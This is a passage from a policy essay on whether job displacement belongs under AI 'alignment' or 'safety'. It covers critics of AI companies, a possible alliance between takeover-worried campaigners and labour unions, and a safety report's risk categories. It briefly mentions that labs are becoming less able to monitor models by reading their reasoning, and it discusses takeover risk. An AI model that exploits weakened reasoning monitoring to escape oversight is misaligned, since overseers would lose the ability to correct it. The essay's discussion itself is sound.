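### Critics who blame the companies

Like Christiano, some of the industry's harshest critics would not want job loss included in alignment. The article in The Conversation objects to the whole idea of alignment because it presents AI companies as protecting people from rogue machines, when the companies may themselves be building harmful products. The article argues for starting with existing harms, including the exploitation of workers and the misuse of data, and for treating safety as a social problem as well as a technical one. It grants that alignment research may still be useful.

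The article is less convincing on extinction. It compares people who worry about superintelligent AI to Pascal, who thought the possibility of heaven and hell was reason enough to believe in God. That would be a fair criticism of someone who put the chance of a takeover at one in a billion, but Christiano's estimate of the danger was far higher, and people ordinarily insure against risks of that size.

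Nick Couldry, who studies media and society, criticizes AI companies without dismissing the risk to human survival. In Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), he describes how two employees resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic in September because they no longer believed the companies were taking that risk seriously. That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company was becoming less able to monitor its models by reading the reasoning they write out. Pachocki still proposed only to pace the development of AI that improves itself, because a company that gave it up could not stay at the frontier. Couldry concludes that the deeper misalignment is between human life and a technology that companies develop almost entirely for profit, national competition and efficiency. His book *Predatory AI* extends the criticism to the damage AI is doing at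 work, in education and in the arts.

If Couldry is right, the dispute over attention is partly a mistake, because people who fear extinction and people who fear for the clerks are worried about two results of the same cause and could join forces against it. His account of why companies hurry is persuasive, but he goes too far in calling the misalignment inevitable. He himself reports that OpenAI decided, three weeks after Pachocki's post, to hold back a model it had planned to release. States without capitalism have also raced to build dangerous technology, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. A publicly owned laboratory would find its models' reasoning just as hard to read, and the clerks would lose their jobs to the agent even if engineers understood it perfectly. Changing who owns AI might help with both problems, but each would still need its own solution.

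### An alliance with labour

People who want to restrict AI because they fear a takeover have a practical reason to talk about jobs. Few voters have strong opinions about deceptive models, but nearly everyone understands being replaced at work. Trade unions have members, money, long experience of bargaining with powerful companies, and the ability to strike. Sanders and Schneier cite a survey in which Americans said by a wide margin that AI is moving too fast, so many are already sympathetic. If campaigners treated job loss as part of the same problem as takeover, labour movements might help them win limits on AI that they could not win alone.

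Unions have already begun to act. Hazra and colleagues point to the Writers Guild of America, which has negotiated contracts covering AI in scriptwriting, and to a campaign by the Communications Workers of America to organise technology and video game workers. Unions and researchers could agree on some measures. Requiring a person to approve important decisions would keep some people in work and make it harder for AI to act without supervision. Slower deployment would give workers time to adapt and researchers time to test AI systems.

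But unions and campaigners against AI takeover ultimately want different things. The clerks' union would have done its job well if it won the clerks enough compensation to cover their losses. The firm could afford this and still gain from the agent, and the union would then have no reason to keep opposing the agent. Someone who fears a takeover would have gained nothing and lost an ally. A contract about who writes scripts also doesn't limit how capable the next model can be.

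The two groups might object to different systems. An ordinary program that processes invoices can displace thousands of clerks without threatening anyone's survival, while a far more dangerous model may displace hardly anyone if a company uses it only for its own research. Restrictions designed to save jobs would mainly affect the invoice program and might not apply to the more dangerous model.

Campaigners who predicted mass unemployment would also be risking their credibility, because if it didn't arrive, the public might disbelieve their other warnings. The evidence of displacement so far is real but limited, and it mostly concerns young people in occupations exposed to AI. If AI safety became known as a union cause, politicians who dislike unions might oppose measures against AI takeover that they would otherwise support. And workers who discovered that campaigners cared about jobs only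 as a way to slow AI would be right to feel used.

None of this rules out an alliance. People often cooperate on a law for different reasons, without sharing a definition of alignment. An open statement of where their interests overlap would probably last longer than a claim that they had been fighting for the same thing all along. It would also need to cover people who care about workers but don't want to slow AI down. Hazra and colleagues, for example, see the logic of slowing progress but think it may move development to other countries, so they prefer to help workers adapt and to make developers take account of workers' interests.

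### A broad "safety" and a narrow "alignment"

One compromise is to let "safety" cover work and wellbeing and to keep "alignment" for what an AI system is trying to do. Bengio and colleagues come close to this in their report, which divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places misalignment under malfunctions, as a factor that makes loss of control more likely. It places labour market effects under systemic risks, which arise from how AI changes people's behaviour, organisations and society rather than directly from what the AI can do.

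The division is sensible because the remedies differ and mostly require different expertise. Bengio and colleagues discuss techniques for countering misalignment by examining a model's internal workings, monitoring its reasoning and using some AI systems to oversee others. For the labour market, they discuss pacing deployment, favouring AI that creates new tasks for people, and collecting better data on how firms use AI.

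The objection that a word can cover too much also applies to "safety". For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report to risks that emerge at the frontier of AI's capabilities. They kept labour but left out bias, privacy, environmental effects and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. As a result, the use of creative work without payment, one of the six risks that Hazra and colleagues describe, was no longer in an official account of AI safety. Moving a problem from "alignment" to "safety" therefore only postpones the decision about what to exclude.

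The report's own definitions also complicate this compromise. Its glossary defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. The clerks' agent works as intended and nobody uses it maliciously, so it counts as safe, even though its effects belong in a report on AI safety. The glossary defines alignment fairly broadly, as a tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole. Someone could therefore use the glossary to argue that the agent is misaligned with society, although Bengio and colleagues do not use the word that way when they discuss jobs.

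Their categories suit the other two cases less well. They discuss AI companions as a systemic risk to human autonomy, but also note that some researchers want more work on socioaffective alignment, which would change how the companion itself behaves. So a systemic risk can have a remedy within alignment. Their chapter on the labour market covers jobs, wages and inequality, but not software that sets the pace of work. If the warehouse managers did not want injuries, the system has malfunctioned. But if they knew of the injuries and accepted them, there is no malfunction, and no malicious use either, because they don't aim to hurt anyone. The case fits under systemic risks only because that category includes changes in how organisations behave.

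People who want work included in alignment may see the compromise as a polite way of excluding them. Alignment has prestige and dedicated funding, and a problem classed under "systemic risks" may get neither. There are some signs that safety organisations are interested. The Center for AI Safety is best known for its warnings about extinction, but its July newsletter, *AISN #77*, covered an open letter calling for action on near-term economic disruption (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A newsletter item is a small commitment, though. Hazra and colleagues' complaint was about AI safety, so telling them that work already belongs there does not answer it unless somebody in the field studies it.
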